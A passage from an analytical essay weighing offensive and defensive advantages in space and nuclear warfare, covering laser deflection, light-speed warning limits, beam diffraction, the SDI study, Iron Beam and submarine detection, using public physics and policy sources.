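| One light-day | 10 m/s | 7 × 10^9 J | 16 million |
| One light-hour | 250 m/s | 1.7 × 10^11 J | 700,000 |
| One light-minute | 15,000 m/s | 1 × 10^13 J | 11,000 |

Deflecting an ordinary missile also takes a smaller push when it is farther away. The engineering blog ToughSF's *Space Warship Design III Final* (2016) estimates that a laser has to change a missile's sideways speed by hundreds of meters per second at 1 kilometer, but by only a few meters per second at 100 kilometers.

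*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that deflecting a million-tonne projectile by pushing it sideways at 25 meters per second would take a lot of energy, about 10^20 joules. But at 90 percent of light speed that projectile would carry about 10^26 joules, a million times more, so the defender would keep the advantage despite needing a powerful push.

Beam losses are a bigger problem. A 1-kilogram projectile might be 10 centimeters wide, so a beam 100 meters wide would put only about a millionth of its light on the target. The laser would then have to emit 7 × 10^15 joules, a sixteenth of the projectile's energy. If the beam were more than about 400 meters wide, the defender would use more energy than the projectile carries.

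The projectile can also correct its course. Measured on board, where time runs more slowly, the push changes its velocity by 24 meters per second. An engine with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometers per second can cancel that with about 8 grams of propellant. If nine-tenths of the projectile's mass is propellant, it can cancel about 290 such pushes. With the 100-meter beam, the defender would have to emit about 2 × 10^18 joules to use up the propellant, which is 18 times the projectile's own energy, so on these figures the attacker has the advantage.

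The defender can regain the energy advantage by using the laser to boil material off the projectile's surface. Vapor that leaves at 10 kilometers per second carries about 60,000 times as much momentum per joule as light does. Ejecting 2.4 grams of it sideways gives the same push as 7 × 10^9 joules of light, but takes only about 100,000 joules. Even if the defender makes 290 corrections and only a millionth of the beam's energy reaches the projectile, the laser would emit about 1/3,000 of the energy the projectile carries.

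This works only if the beam is intense enough to boil the surface and the vapor leaves in a useful direction. ToughSF points out that a missile can turn its nose toward the laser to reduce the sideways push. Lasers at the target would mostly push the projectile backward, so the defender needs lasers far to the side of its path. If the beam vaporized the whole projectile, the vapor would keep coming at nearly the same speed but spread out. Vapor that expanded at 1 kilometer per second for the rest of the flight would form a cloud about 42,000 kilometers in radius, and the Earth would intercept only about 2 percent of it.

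Splitting the projectile makes the defender's task harder. A thousand 1-gram pieces carry the same total energy, but less laser light hits each one. If the lasers have to aim at every piece separately, they must emit about a hundred times as much energy in total. Decoys help the attacker less than they would in a slower attack. A 10-gram decoy moving at 90 percent of light speed carries as much energy as 280 kilotons of TNT, so launching it takes as much energy as launching a real weapon of the same mass.

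*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* calls interception "extraordinarily difficult" because the defender would have to match the projectile's speed or put a barrier exactly in its path. A defender with a laser needs to do neither, but must still find the projectile early enough, which depends more on information than on energy.

### Machines that use the target's own resources

According to the same essay, the best weapon for a war between galaxies is a swarm of self-replicating machines, because the target supplies the material and energy for its own destruction. In its example, a million machines arrive and each produces ten more every 5,000 years. After 55,000 years there are about 10^17 of them, far more than the number of stars in the galaxy.

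Such an attack takes little energy to start. Launching a million 10,000-tonne machines at a tenth of light speed takes at least 4.5 × 10^27 joules, which the Sun gives off in about 12 seconds.

Destroying a new arrival takes little energy too. Vaporizing 10,000 tonnes of rock or metal takes around 10^14 joules, while launching a machine of that weight takes tens of millions of times more. But if the defender waits, the number of machines and the energy needed to destroy them grow tenfold every 5,000 years. The defender could still find and destroy a missed machine's descendants while they were few, so a single miss would not necessarily defeat the defense, contrary to the essay's claim.

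### What each defense costs

The next table compares four defenses against threats from the cases above. The figures for depth and moving away are minimums that leave out wasted energy and machinery.

| Defense | What the defender uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Armor | About 12 million tonnes of rock vaporized for each 1-kilogram projectile stopped | Each hit destroys material that the defender must replace |
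| Depth | About 5 × 10^11 J to lift the rock from a 10,000-cubic-meter chamber 1.8 km down, safe from roughly 28 megatons | The chamber needs entrances, and a strong enough beam destroys the planet |
| Deflection | Between 10^5 and 7 × 10^9 J absorbed by a 1-kilogram projectile one light-day away | Wide beams and late detection raise the cost sharply |
| Moving away | About 5 × 10^12 J to change a million-tonne habitat's speed by 100 m/s | A projectile can follow |

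Deflection takes the least energy for a single projectile, but the defender has to use that energy again for each one. A deep chamber takes most of its energy to build and then protects against repeated attacks, though it can't protect anything that needs open space or sheds a lot of heat. Moving away is most useful against beams aimed with old information about the target's position. It works best for objects with little mass, because the energy needed is proportional to mass. Iran could not move the centrifuges at Fordow out of danger, but it also had about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a year after the strikes the IAEA had no information about that uranium.

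Armor is more efficient when it is thin and far from the target. If a projectile moving at 90 percent of light speed hits a gram of stationary dust, the collision releases the energy of about 28 kilotons of TNT. Much of that energy would pass through a small projectile, but the rest could break it apart early enough for the pieces to miss. The defender would still need to spread dust across every likely path and replace it as it drifted away.

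The attacker needs less energy than the defender when the target cannot move and the attack arrives with its energy intact, especially if the target is soft or contains fuel. The defender needs less when the target lies under enough rock, or when the defender can deflect a weapon long before it arrives. For projectiles near light speed, the defender can have a 3,000-fold energy advantage if its lasers can boil the projectile's surface and drive the vapor sideways. If they cannot, the attacker can have an 18-fold advantage.

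## How much warning the speed of light allows

Lasers can deflect a projectile with little energy only if they reach it early, so the defender's energy advantage depends on warning. The speed of light limits how much warning the defender can get, however good its sensors are.

### The warning-time formula

Suppose an attacker at distance d launches a projectile at speed βc, where c is the speed of light and β is between 0 and 1.

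1. Light from the launch reaches the target after a time d/c.
2. The projectile reaches the target after a time d/(βc).
3. The longest possible warning is the difference, (d/c)(1/β − 1).

A weapon traveling at 90 percent of light speed gives a warning of one ninth of the time light takes to make the trip. At 99 percent, the warning is one ninety-ninth of that time. A beam travels at light speed, so it gives no warning.

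| Distance | Warning at 50% of light speed | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Sun (1 astronomical unit) | 8 minutes | 55 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Nearest star (4.2 light-years) | 4.2 years | 170 days | 15 days |
| 200 light-years | 200 years | 22 years | 2 years |
| Andromeda (2.5 million light-years) | 2.5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

These figures apply only if the defender sees the launch, which the attacker may be able to hide. If the defender notices the projectile later, the formula still works, with d as the projectile's distance when the first light the defender detected left it.

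Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, estimates that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect a simple interstellar probe heading for the Earth at 12 percent of light speed when it was 10 to 20 astronomical units away. He puts the warning at 12 to 24 hours, but that is roughly the probe's whole flight time from those distances. Subtracting the time its light takes to arrive leaves about 10 to 20 hours. A projectile at 99 percent of light speed, first seen at the same distances, would leave the defender 50 to 100 seconds.

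The projectile has already covered most of the distance when the defender first sees it, and it keeps coming while the defender's laser light travels out to meet it. If the defender sees it at distance x and fires at once from the target, the light meets it at a distance of x(1 − β)/(1 + β). This is x/19 at 90 percent of light speed and x/199 at 99 percent.

The earlier deflection example assumed that the lasers reached a projectile one light-day away. To hit it there, the defender would have to spot it 19 light-days away if it travels at 90 percent of light speed, and 199 light-days away at 99 percent. A telescope like Korhonen's couldn't spot the projectile at either distance, but a defender who saw it launched from the nearest star, about 1,500 light-days away, would have enough warning.

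### Weapons that arrive with their own image

People who doubt the defender's advantage often object that a weapon near light speed arrives almost together with the light that reveals it, so nobody could see it coming. This is true of beams. For projectiles, it depends on the distance and on how long the defender needs to respond. If the defender needs a time T and the projectile travels at a fraction β of the speed of light c, the warning is too short at any distance less than cTβ/(1 − β).

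| Time the defender needs | Objection succeeds within, at 90% of light speed | At 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9 light-minutes | 99 light-minutes |
| 1 day | 9 light-days | 99 light-days |
| 1 year | 9 light-years | 99 light-years |
| 1,000 years | 9,000 light-years | 99,000 light-years |

The objection is therefore strong inside a planetary system, where even a defender who needs only a minute to prepare may be too slow. Between neighboring stars, it holds if the defender needs months to prepare, but not if the defender's lasers are ready to fire. Between galaxies, it mostly fails, as long as the defender notices the projectiles early in their flight.

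*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* disputes this last point. It calls 25,000 years "extremely short" for a galactic civilization that has to defend its whole volume, whereas Wiblin treats even decades or centuries as useful time to react. A galaxy could not agree on a plan in 25,000 years, but each region could follow a plan made long before, because light from the launch reaches every region before the projectiles do.

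An attacker could cut the warning further by launching faster. At 99.99 percent of light speed, a projectile from Andromeda would give only 250 years of warning, a hundredth of the warning at 99 percent, for about 11 times the energy per kilogram. The surprise would be worth the extra energy to some attackers, but the fastest projectiles could also be easier to notice. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, argue that matter and radiation in space, including the faint microwave glow left over from the early universe, limit fast objects to somewhat less than light speed. They add that an extremely fast object may scatter this glow into a distinctive signal that others could detect from far away. That signal would still arrive only slightly ahead of the projectile.

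### Old information for the attacker

The light lag that shortens the defender's warning also makes the attacker's information old. An attacker at distance d sees the target as it was d/c ago, and a beam takes another d/c to arrive, so the information used to aim the beam is 2d/c old by the time it arrives.

Korhonen estimates that if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the Milky Way, neighbors would be about 200 light-years apart, and an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. With 100,000 civilizations, it would be almost 900 years old. He sees a risk to the attacker that the victim might have developed better weapons in the meantime. A technologically mature victim would have no better weapons to develop, but it could still have moved, built new habitats or sent out colonists.

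A target that keeps moving unpredictably, as Millidge's habitats do, can make this old information nearly useless. Lukas, a commenter in an online discussion of threats to a galactic civilization, cites the same argument as a reason to put the chance that offense has the advantage below 50 percent, though he stresses that it is only one argument.

A target that dodges with constant acceleration a moves ½at² from its predicted position in time t. The attacker's information is 2d/c old when the shot arrives, so the target can be anywhere within about ½a(2d/c)² of that position. This radius grows with the square of the distance, so the area the attacker has to cover grows with the fourth power, and an attacker ten times as far away has to cover 10,000 times the area.

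| Distance of attacker | Age of information | Target's acceleration | Radius the target can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 astronomical unit | 17 minutes | 0.01 m/s² | 5 km |
| 100 astronomical units | 28 hours | 10⁻⁶ m/s² | 5 km |
| 1 light-year | 2 years | 10⁻⁶ m/s² | 2 million km |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 10⁻⁶ m/s² | 200 million km |

The first target is a fairly nimble ship that can accelerate at about a thousandth of Earth's surface gravity. The others are slow habitats with a ten-thousandth of the ship's acceleration. An attacker 100 astronomical units away can still hit part of such a habitat, if it is 10 kilometers wide, by aiming at the center of its predicted position. At 1 light-year, a beam 2,000 kilometers wide would cover only one four-millionth of the area the habitat could have reached.

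Steady thrust also helps the defender between neighboring stars. In the earlier example of a habitat 10 light-years from its attacker, a single change of speed left the spread-out laser more than 20 times as strong as sunlight at Earth. If the habitat instead accelerates at 10⁻⁶ m/s² for the whole 20 years, the same laser is only about twice as strong as sunlight at Earth.

But the defender doesn't know when the attacker will fire, so it has to keep dodging. At 10⁻⁶ m/s², the engine changes the habitat's speed by about 32 meters per second each year, or 320 kilometers per second over 10,000 years. Few rockets could sustain that acceleration for so long, though a habitat near a star might use the pressure of starlight instead. A target limited to a fixed total change in speed eventually has to coast, after which the area it can reach grows only with the square of the distance. These estimates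 assume straight-line motion and ignore the pull of nearby stars. They apply only to beams, since projectiles can steer.

Even constant random movement doesn't hide a target perfectly. *An Introduction to Evasion Games* (Washburn, 1971) reviews a problem in which a bomber attacks a battleship with a bomb that takes a fixed time to fall. If the ship were equally likely to be anywhere it could reach, the chance of a hit would be the area the bomb destroys divided by the area the ship could reach. The ship can't achieve this, because it doesn't know when the bomber will drop the bomb. If it turns rarely, the bomber can predict its position from its present course, and if it turns very often, the turns cancel out and it stays close to where it started.

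Mathematicians have solved a simple version exactly. A ship moves one space left or right along a line each turn, and a bomber drops a bomb that takes two turns to land. By then the ship can be in any of three places. If it reverses direction with probability x each turn, it ends two spaces ahead with probability (1 − x)², back where it started with probability x, and two spaces behind with probability x(1 − x). The ship does best when the first two probabilities are equal, which makes x about 0.38. The bomber's chance of a hit is then also about 0.38, the lowest the ship can guarantee, compared with one in three if the ship could make all three places equally likely.

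The penalty is larger against a weaker weapon. By Washburn's approximation for movement along a line, a weapon that covers a thousandth of the places the ship could reach hits about one time in 400 instead of the ideal one in 1,000. Washburn limits the ship's speed but lets it turn instantly, so the figures would differ for a habitat that accelerates slowly. But a penalty of this size would matter little at 1 light-year, where the ideal chance of a hit is one in 4 million.

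Old information also makes it harder to prevent retaliation. According to Korhonen, an attacker must identify the essential targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and escape punishment by third parties. If the attacker is 95 percent sure of meeting each condition, and the four are independent, it has a 19 percent chance of suffering a counterattack. At 90 percent, the chance is 34 percent. If there are only two rivals, the last condition doesn't apply, and the chances fall to 14 and 27 percent. These percentages are illustrative, but the first three conditions become harder to meet as the attacker's information gets older.

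### Minutes of warning on Earth

Missiles on Earth travel far slower than light, so nearly the whole flight can serve as warning. According to Lewis, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, land-based missiles can fly between Russia and the United States in less than 30 minutes. Submarines can launch from much closer, so their missiles may arrive in 10 to 15 minutes.

According to Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, an American infrared satellite detects a Russian missile's hot exhaust about a minute after launch. Crews then have to confirm the attack and report it before the president can decide how to respond.

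Lewis calculates that the United States needs 2 minutes to launch its land-based missiles and 12 to launch those on submarines, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for everything else, including the president's decision. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that a president would have at most 10 minutes to decide whether to fire the land-based missiles. David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists also estimated "maybe 10 minutes" in The Independent's article on a possible North Korean attack, *Donald Trump would have '10 minutes to react'*.

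The hurry to launch comes mainly from missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy can destroy on the ground. Launch on warning means firing them after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, trace the idea through decades of American planning. A 1968 Air Force history suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarines that could strike the silos. According to a 1975 report, Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The option entered the official nuclear war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

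The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* replies that the United States does not rely on launch on warning, because the president has other ways to respond. This is consistent with the historical record, since a country can plan for an option without relying on it. But having other options doesn't give the president more time to decide whether to launch on warning.

Two false alarms show how dangerous it can be to have so little time to decide. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the exhaust of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly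 because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. In both cases, people had time to doubt the warnings.

Hypersonic glide weapons could leave less time for such doubts because they fly much lower than the warheads of ordinary long-range missiles. They are not necessarily faster, since those warheads already travel at about 7 kilometers per second. A radar on the ground can detect a warhead 1,000 kilometers up from more than 3,000 kilometers away. The Earth's curve hides a glider at 40 kilometers until it is about 700 kilometers away, or roughly two minutes from the radar at 5 to 6 kilometers per second. Infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches the glider, so the low flight path mainly delays radar confirmation rather than the first alert. The glider can also turn, which makes its target harder to predict.

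Automating the decision to retaliate would save some of the lost minutes, but would remove the people who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Moving weapons out of vulnerable silos is a safer way to gain time, because a country that expects its weapons to survive can wait until it is sure it is under attack.

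Korhonen thinks that interstellar distances would largely remove the need to respond quickly, because flights would take decades or centuries and a victim would not need to keep its weapons on alert. His reasoning is partly mistaken, because a long flight doesn't guarantee a long warning. If a projectile leaves the nearest star at 99 percent of light speed, it flies for more than four years, but the light from its launch arrives only 15 days before it does. Whether a victim can wait to respond depends more on whether its weapons would survive. If they are scattered and hidden, it can retaliate years after the attack.

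Rivals within one planetary system would have the least warning. A projectile fired from 1 astronomical unit away at 90 percent of light speed would arrive 55 seconds after the defender saw the launch, so machines would have to begin the defense. They could fire lasers to deflect the projectile without launching a counterattack. A false alarm would then waste some energy, and people could take as long as they needed to decide whether to retaliate.

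## How far beam weapons can reach

A laser gives its target no warning, but its beam weakens with distance. Even a perfect beam spreads, because light waves from different parts of a mirror stay in step only within a narrow cone. If a round mirror of diameter D focuses light of wavelength λ on a target at distance L, the bright central spot has a diameter of about 2.44λL/D and holds about 84 percent of the power. At 1,000 kilometers, a 1-meter mirror focuses light with a wavelength of 1 micrometer to a spot 2.4 meters wide.

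At twice the distance, a laser's spot is twice as wide, so the same power covers four times the area. To restore the original intensity, the laser needs four times the power, a mirror twice as wide, or half the wavelength.

### From a bright spot to a destroyed target

A laser usually has to stay on one spot for a while, and engineers call this period the dwell time. A 100-kilowatt laser with a 50-centimeter mirror and a wavelength of 1 micrometer has an ideal spot about 5 centimeters wide at 10 kilometers. Melting through nearly 4 millimeters of aluminum takes about 1 kilojoule per square centimeter. If the metal absorbs a tenth of the light, the laser needs about 2 seconds. At 100 kilometers it needs almost 4 minutes, and the beam must stay on the spot throughout.

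Air limits how far a beam can reach. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society examined whether beams could stop nuclear missiles. *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, describes the main losses. Air molecules scatter short wavelengths and water vapor absorbs long ones, so the best wavelengths for a laser on the ground are 0.4 to 1 micrometer. Clouds can block the beam entirely. The group estimated that five widely separated sites would give a 99.7 percent chance of at least one clear sky, which implies that bad weather blocks any single site about 31 percent of the time.

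Turbulence also bends the beam. A flexible mirror can correct for this by distorting the beam in advance. The group thought each mirror in a missile defense would need more than 10,000 actuators to shape it, but experiments had used fewer than 100. A powerful beam also heats the air it passes through, and the heated air spreads the beam. This effect, called thermal blooming, can cancel part of the benefit of extra power.

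A laser in space avoids the air but has trouble getting rid of heat. Excimer lasers, which produce ultraviolet pulses from excited gas, turned only 2 to 7 percent of their input energy into light. At 5 percent, a laser that emits 1 gigawatt also produces 19 gigawatts of heat. A radiator at 1,000 kelvin radiates about 57 kilowatts per square meter, so removing that heat would take a third of a square kilometer of radiator. Power is a problem too. Bloembergen and colleagues calculated that supplying 1 gigawatt to a weapon in orbit would burn more than 5 tons of chemical fuel per minute.

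### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The study was a response to President Ronald Reagan's March 1983 call for a system to destroy ballistic missiles before they reached American soil. That call led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, which investigated lasers and particle beams, some in orbit and some on the ground with relay mirrors in space.

The best time to hit a missile is while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. The group estimated that the Soviet Union could deploy half a million or more warheads and decoys, so even a defense that destroyed 80 percent of the missiles early would leave 100,000 or more objects to track. But the lasers of the time were far too weak to destroy missiles while their engines were burning.

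| Type of laser | Best result by 1987 | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100-fold |
| Atomic iodine | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000-fold |
| Excimer | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 10,000-fold |
| Free-electron, at 1 micrometer | About 1 megawatt at its peak | 100,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold |

The lasers also had to keep good beam quality, meaning a spot close to the diffraction limit. Doubling the spot's width cuts the intensity to a quarter. Hydrogen fluoride lasers came closest to the required power, but their wavelength of 2.8 micrometers makes a spot almost eight times the area of one at 1 micrometer.

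If such a laser has a 10-meter mirror and fires at a booster 3,000 kilometers away, its spot is about 2 meters wide. At 200 kilowatts, it would need more than 3 minutes to deliver 1 kilojoule per square centimeter, which is most of a typical booster's burn time. At 20 megawatts, it would need 2 seconds and could then be aimed at other missiles.

The attacker could lengthen the 2-second dwell time again, to about a minute, by spinning the booster and coating it. Spinning spreads the heat around the booster's whole circumference, which cuts the average heating about threefold if the beam's spot is as wide as the booster, and more if the spot is narrower. A coating of 1 gram per square centimeter that absorbs 10 kilojoules per gram as it vaporizes would add only about 1.3 tonnes to a booster 2 meters wide and 20 meters long. A polished surface that reflects 90 percent of the light also helps,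 but only at the right wavelengths and only until dirt or heat damages it.

Bloembergen and colleagues thought the attacker's options, including attacks on the laser stations, might be easier and cheaper to develop than the defense. Large mirrors in orbit are more fragile than boosters and follow known paths, so a laser too weak to stop missiles could still destroy the laser stations. The group did not estimate costs, although the US government had said that any defense must be cheaper to expand than the attack.

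The group concluded that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether such a defense could work. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*, Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) disagreed about whether this was too pessimistic, with Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory taking the more optimistic side. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* argued that the physicists treated all lasers as the same and underrated recent progress. The first objection is wrong, since the group gave a separate estimate for each type. The second is harder to dismiss as a claim about 1987, but nearly four decades later no country has a beam weapon that can defend it against nuclear missiles.

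### The Airborne Laser

A laser needs less range if it is brought closer to its target. The US Airborne Laser was a Boeing 747 carrying an atomic iodine laser of about 1 megawatt, some 200 times as powerful as the best laser of that type in 1987. In February 2010 it destroyed a ballistic missile in flight off California.

Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, had already told Congress in 2009 that the laser would have to be 20 to 30 times more powerful for the aircraft to fire from a useful distance. Without that improvement, a plane waiting for Iranian missiles would have had to circle inside Iran's borders, where it would have been an easy target. Gates also said the plan required 10 to 20 aircraft at about $1.5 billion each. The Pentagon ended the program in 2011, after spending more than $5 billion.

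The shortfall was so large because diffraction spreads a laser beam as it travels. Firing from five times as far away with the same mirror and dwell time takes 25 times the power. The test showed that a laser can destroy a missile, but it did not show that a laser can do this from a position where it would survive.

### Laser air defense in 2026

Lasers are more practical against small targets that come close. Israel's Iron Beam has a power of about 100 kilowatts and a range of up to 10 kilometers, according to SlashGear's *'Changes The Rules'*. That is half the power of the best chemical lasers in 1987, but Iron Beam runs on electricity instead of reactive chemicals. Greenberg (2026), in *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses*, reports that it should destroy a target within 4 to 5 seconds of locking on. A shot costs a few dollars, compared with about $50,000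 for an Israeli Tamir interceptor missile.

Iron Beam's combat record is less clear. The Israeli Defense Ministry says laser systems shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in October 2024. Lappin's *Lasers against Hezbollah* attributes those interceptions to a smaller laser than the full Iron Beam, which the Israeli military received only in December 2025. In March 2026, Ynetnews' *Video appears to show first combat use of Israel’s Iron Beam* described unconfirmed footage of the full system destroying a drone. Rafael also claims battlefield use against Iranian attacks, according to FlightGlobal's *Rafael’s Iron Beam laser air defence system enters operational service in Israel*.

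But a senior defense official said months later that the military had only one Iron Beam and that it was not yet operational (Zomer, August 2026, *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*). In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system* reported that Israel was building more. The air force had said it needed 14 batteries to make a significant difference. The 2024 interceptions are therefore the best-supported combat use. Rafael's claim about the full system is weaker because the company has an interest in it.

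Other countries have shown less publicly. The US Navy's HELIOS, a laser of about 60 kilowatts on a destroyer, shot down several drones in tests. The ship was off the coast of Iran during the 2026 war, but Indian Defense News' *US HELIOS Laser Weapon Challenges Iran’s Drone Warfare* (2026) found no publicly verified combat kills as of March. Shrivastav's *US Laser Weapons Deployed In Strait Of Hormuz* later reported more American lasers in the area and said bad weather and drone swarms were their main limits. Britain has awarded a $428 million contract for DragonFire, which has shot down fast drones in tests. The British government says a DragonFire shot costs about £10 and keeps the weapon's range secret.

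Swarms can overwhelm a laser because it handles one target at a time. A drone flying at 50 meters per second takes 200 seconds to cross Iron Beam's 10-kilometer range, so a laser that needs 5 seconds per target could destroy at most 40 drones that arrive together. It could destroy at most four rockets that arrive together at 500 meters per second. Ballistic missiles are even faster and tougher, and the Jerusalem Post cites projections that lasers able to stop them are at least 5 to 10 years away.

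### Mirrors the size of planets

Engineering may improve enormously by technological maturity, but the diffraction limit will remain. If a mirror 10,000 kilometers wide, a little smaller than the Earth, sent light with a wavelength of 0.5 micrometers from Andromeda to the Milky Way, the beam would spread over 2.5 million light-years to a spot about 2.9 million kilometers wide. The galaxy-wide laser described earlier needs a spot 600 kilometers wide, which would require a transmitter about 48 million kilometers across, or a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

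Both online critiques of intergalactic lasers get this calculation wrong. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* puts the required transmitter width at 10^14 to 10^15 meters, but its own formula gives about 10^11. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* gives a spot width of 20 astronomical units for a planet-sized mirror, a thousand times too large, and concludes that beams are ineffective between galaxies.

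Even the essay's own numbers don't support that conclusion. The essay calculates that a beam powered by the Milky Way's central black hole would deliver 67 times the intensity of sunlight over a spot 3 light-years wide, and says this would not sterilize a planet. But light that strong would heat the Earth's surface to roughly 450 degrees Celsius, which would kill everything on it.

Heat in the transmitter may be a tighter limit than diffraction. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that mirror coatings fail at about 100 kilowatts per square centimeter. At that intensity, a mirror 10,000 kilometers across could emit only about 1/5,000 of the Sun's output. The galaxy-wide laser would need more than a trillion such mirrors to emit 10^35 watts, although a mature civilization would presumably have better coatings.

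These mirrors could work independently. If each one aimed at the same place, their spots would overlap and the full power would land within 2.9 million kilometers. Diffraction would make this weapon slower and less efficient than a tightly focused one, but the Earth would still catch enough power to be blown apart in about two minutes, rather than a few milliseconds.

### Why a sparse array wastes power

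A narrower spot requires the mirrors to work in step as a phased array, so that their waves reinforce each other at the target. The width of the spot then depends on the width of the whole array, even if most of the array is empty space. An attacker can therefore make a spot as narrow as an enormous mirror would without building one, but most of the light misses the spot. Suppose the array has N mirrors, each of width d, spread across a total width D.

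1. One mirror alone lights a region whose width is proportional to λL/d.
2. When N mirrors work in step, their waves add up at the center, so the intensity there is N² times that of one mirror, although the total power is only N times as great.
3. This bright peak has a width proportional to λL/D, so its area is (d/D)² times the area that one mirror lights.
4. The share of the power in the peak is therefore about N² × (d/D)² ÷ N, or N(d/D)², which is roughly the fraction of the array's area that the mirrors fill.

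A million mirrors, each 10,000 kilometers wide, would fill about 4 percent of an array 48 million kilometers across. They would put about 4 percent of their power into the 600-kilometer spot and scatter the rest across the surrounding 3 million kilometers. Filling the array would take about 23 million mirrors.

Spreading the array across a galaxy would be useless. The central spot would be about 30 micrometers wide, thinner than most human hairs, and even a trillion mirrors would put only about one part in 10^16 of their power into it. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that light is too slow to synchronize such an array during a battle. The transmitters could get around this by following a schedule agreed long before, but they would also have to know their positions to within a fraction of a wavelength, a precision that overlapping beams don't need.

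### Which side gains at each distance

To hit a mobile target, an attacker must focus the beam to a small enough spot and know where to aim it. The table compares these two problems for a habitat 10 kilometers wide. As in the earlier estimates, the habitat accelerates steadily at 10⁻⁶ m/s², except in the last row, where it changes its speed once by 100 m/s.

| Distance of attacker | Mirror needed for a 10-kilometer spot | How far the habitat could have moved |
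|---|---|---|
| 1 astronomical unit | 18 m | 0.5 m |
| 100 astronomical units | 1.8 km | 5 km |
| 1 light-year | 1,200 km | 2 million km |
| 10 light-years | 12,000 km | 200 million km |
| 2.5 million light-years | 19 astronomical units | 16 trillion km |

Within a planetary system, beams strongly favor the attacker. A mirror less than 2 kilometers wide can hit the habitat from 100 astronomical units away. Beyond about a light-year, a mobile target is protected much better by the attacker's outdated information about its position than by diffraction, and a wider mirror doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know where to aim. The advantage then passes to a defender who keeps moving, unless the attacker has enough power to flood the whole region where the target could be.

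The defender's own lasers have the same problem. In the earlier deflection example, the beam was 100 meters wide when it reached a projectile one light-day away. A mature civilization could build the mirror this requires, which would be about 320 kilometers wide. But if the laser is at the target and the projectile travels at 90 percent of light speed, the information used to aim is 20 days old when the beam arrives. A projectile that had changed its sideways speed by 10 meters per second would be about 17,000 kilometers from where the defender expected it to be.

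Lasers stationed near the projectile's path would do much better. From one light-second away, a 4-meter mirror makes a spot less than 100 meters wide, and the targeting information is only about 2 seconds old when the beam arrives. Each laser gets only one brief chance, because the projectile crosses its range in about 2 seconds. The defender would need about 30 billion lasers to guard a sphere one light-day in radius, if each laser covered a circle one light-second in radius. A defender with only one rival, who knew which direction the projectiles would come from, could guard a single target with far fewer.

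## Whether targets can stay hidden from the best possible sensors

An attacker cannot aim even the most powerful weapon at a target it cannot find. Concealment matters most for a defender's second-strike forces, which have to survive the attacker's first strike.

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are the main modern example. The American Trident II missile can fly about 12,000 kilometers, so a submarine within range of Beijing could be almost anywhere in the Pacific or Indian Ocean (Coy 2025, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, MIT bachelor's thesis). Coy adds that a submarine is not especially hard to destroy once found.

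The attacker also has to find nearly all of the submarines. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 14 ballistic missile submarines, the number in the American fleet. If those chances are independent, at least one submarine survives 51 percent of the time, and each can carry 20 missiles with several warheads apiece.

### Signal, noise and range

A sensor detects a target when the target's signal stands out from the noise. A radar pulse spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance, and the echo spreads the same way on its return, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The steel in a submarine distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and this distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. The table shows how much farther a sensor could reach if it could detect a signal a tenth as strong.

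| What the sensor detects | How the signal falls with distance | Gain in range |
|---|---|---|
| Heat or light from the target | Square | 3.2 times |
| Sound in the ocean | Between the first power and the square, before absorption | 3.2 to 10 times |
| Magnetic distortion | Cube | 2.2 times |
| Radar echo | Fourth power | 1.8 times |

Another drawback of radar and active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound, is that the target can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the sender can detect the echo, because the echo also has to travel back.

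Because sensors pick up noise, operators can reduce false alarms only by missing more targets. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve and operators accept one false alarm per million readings. They must then ignore any reading less than 4.75 standard deviations above the average noise level. A submarine whose signal adds 3 standard deviations would be missed in 96 percent of readings. Listening four times as long for each reading would double the signal relative to the noise, and the submarine would be missed in about 11 percent.

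At sea, listening for longer helps less because the paths that sound takes through the water keep changing. Stefanick (2025) writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that an ocean search can involve thousands or millions of decisions every hour about whether a submarine is present. Even a very low rate of false alarms could therefore keep searchers busy investigating false detections.

### Finding a submarine

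Seawater blocks most of the signals that sensors use in air. A radio wave at 10 kilohertz loses 63 percent of its amplitude every 2.5 meters, and higher frequencies fade faster. The *Non-acoustic Sub Detection Primer* says that lasers can currently sense objects down to about 200 meters and that some people expect this to reach 500.

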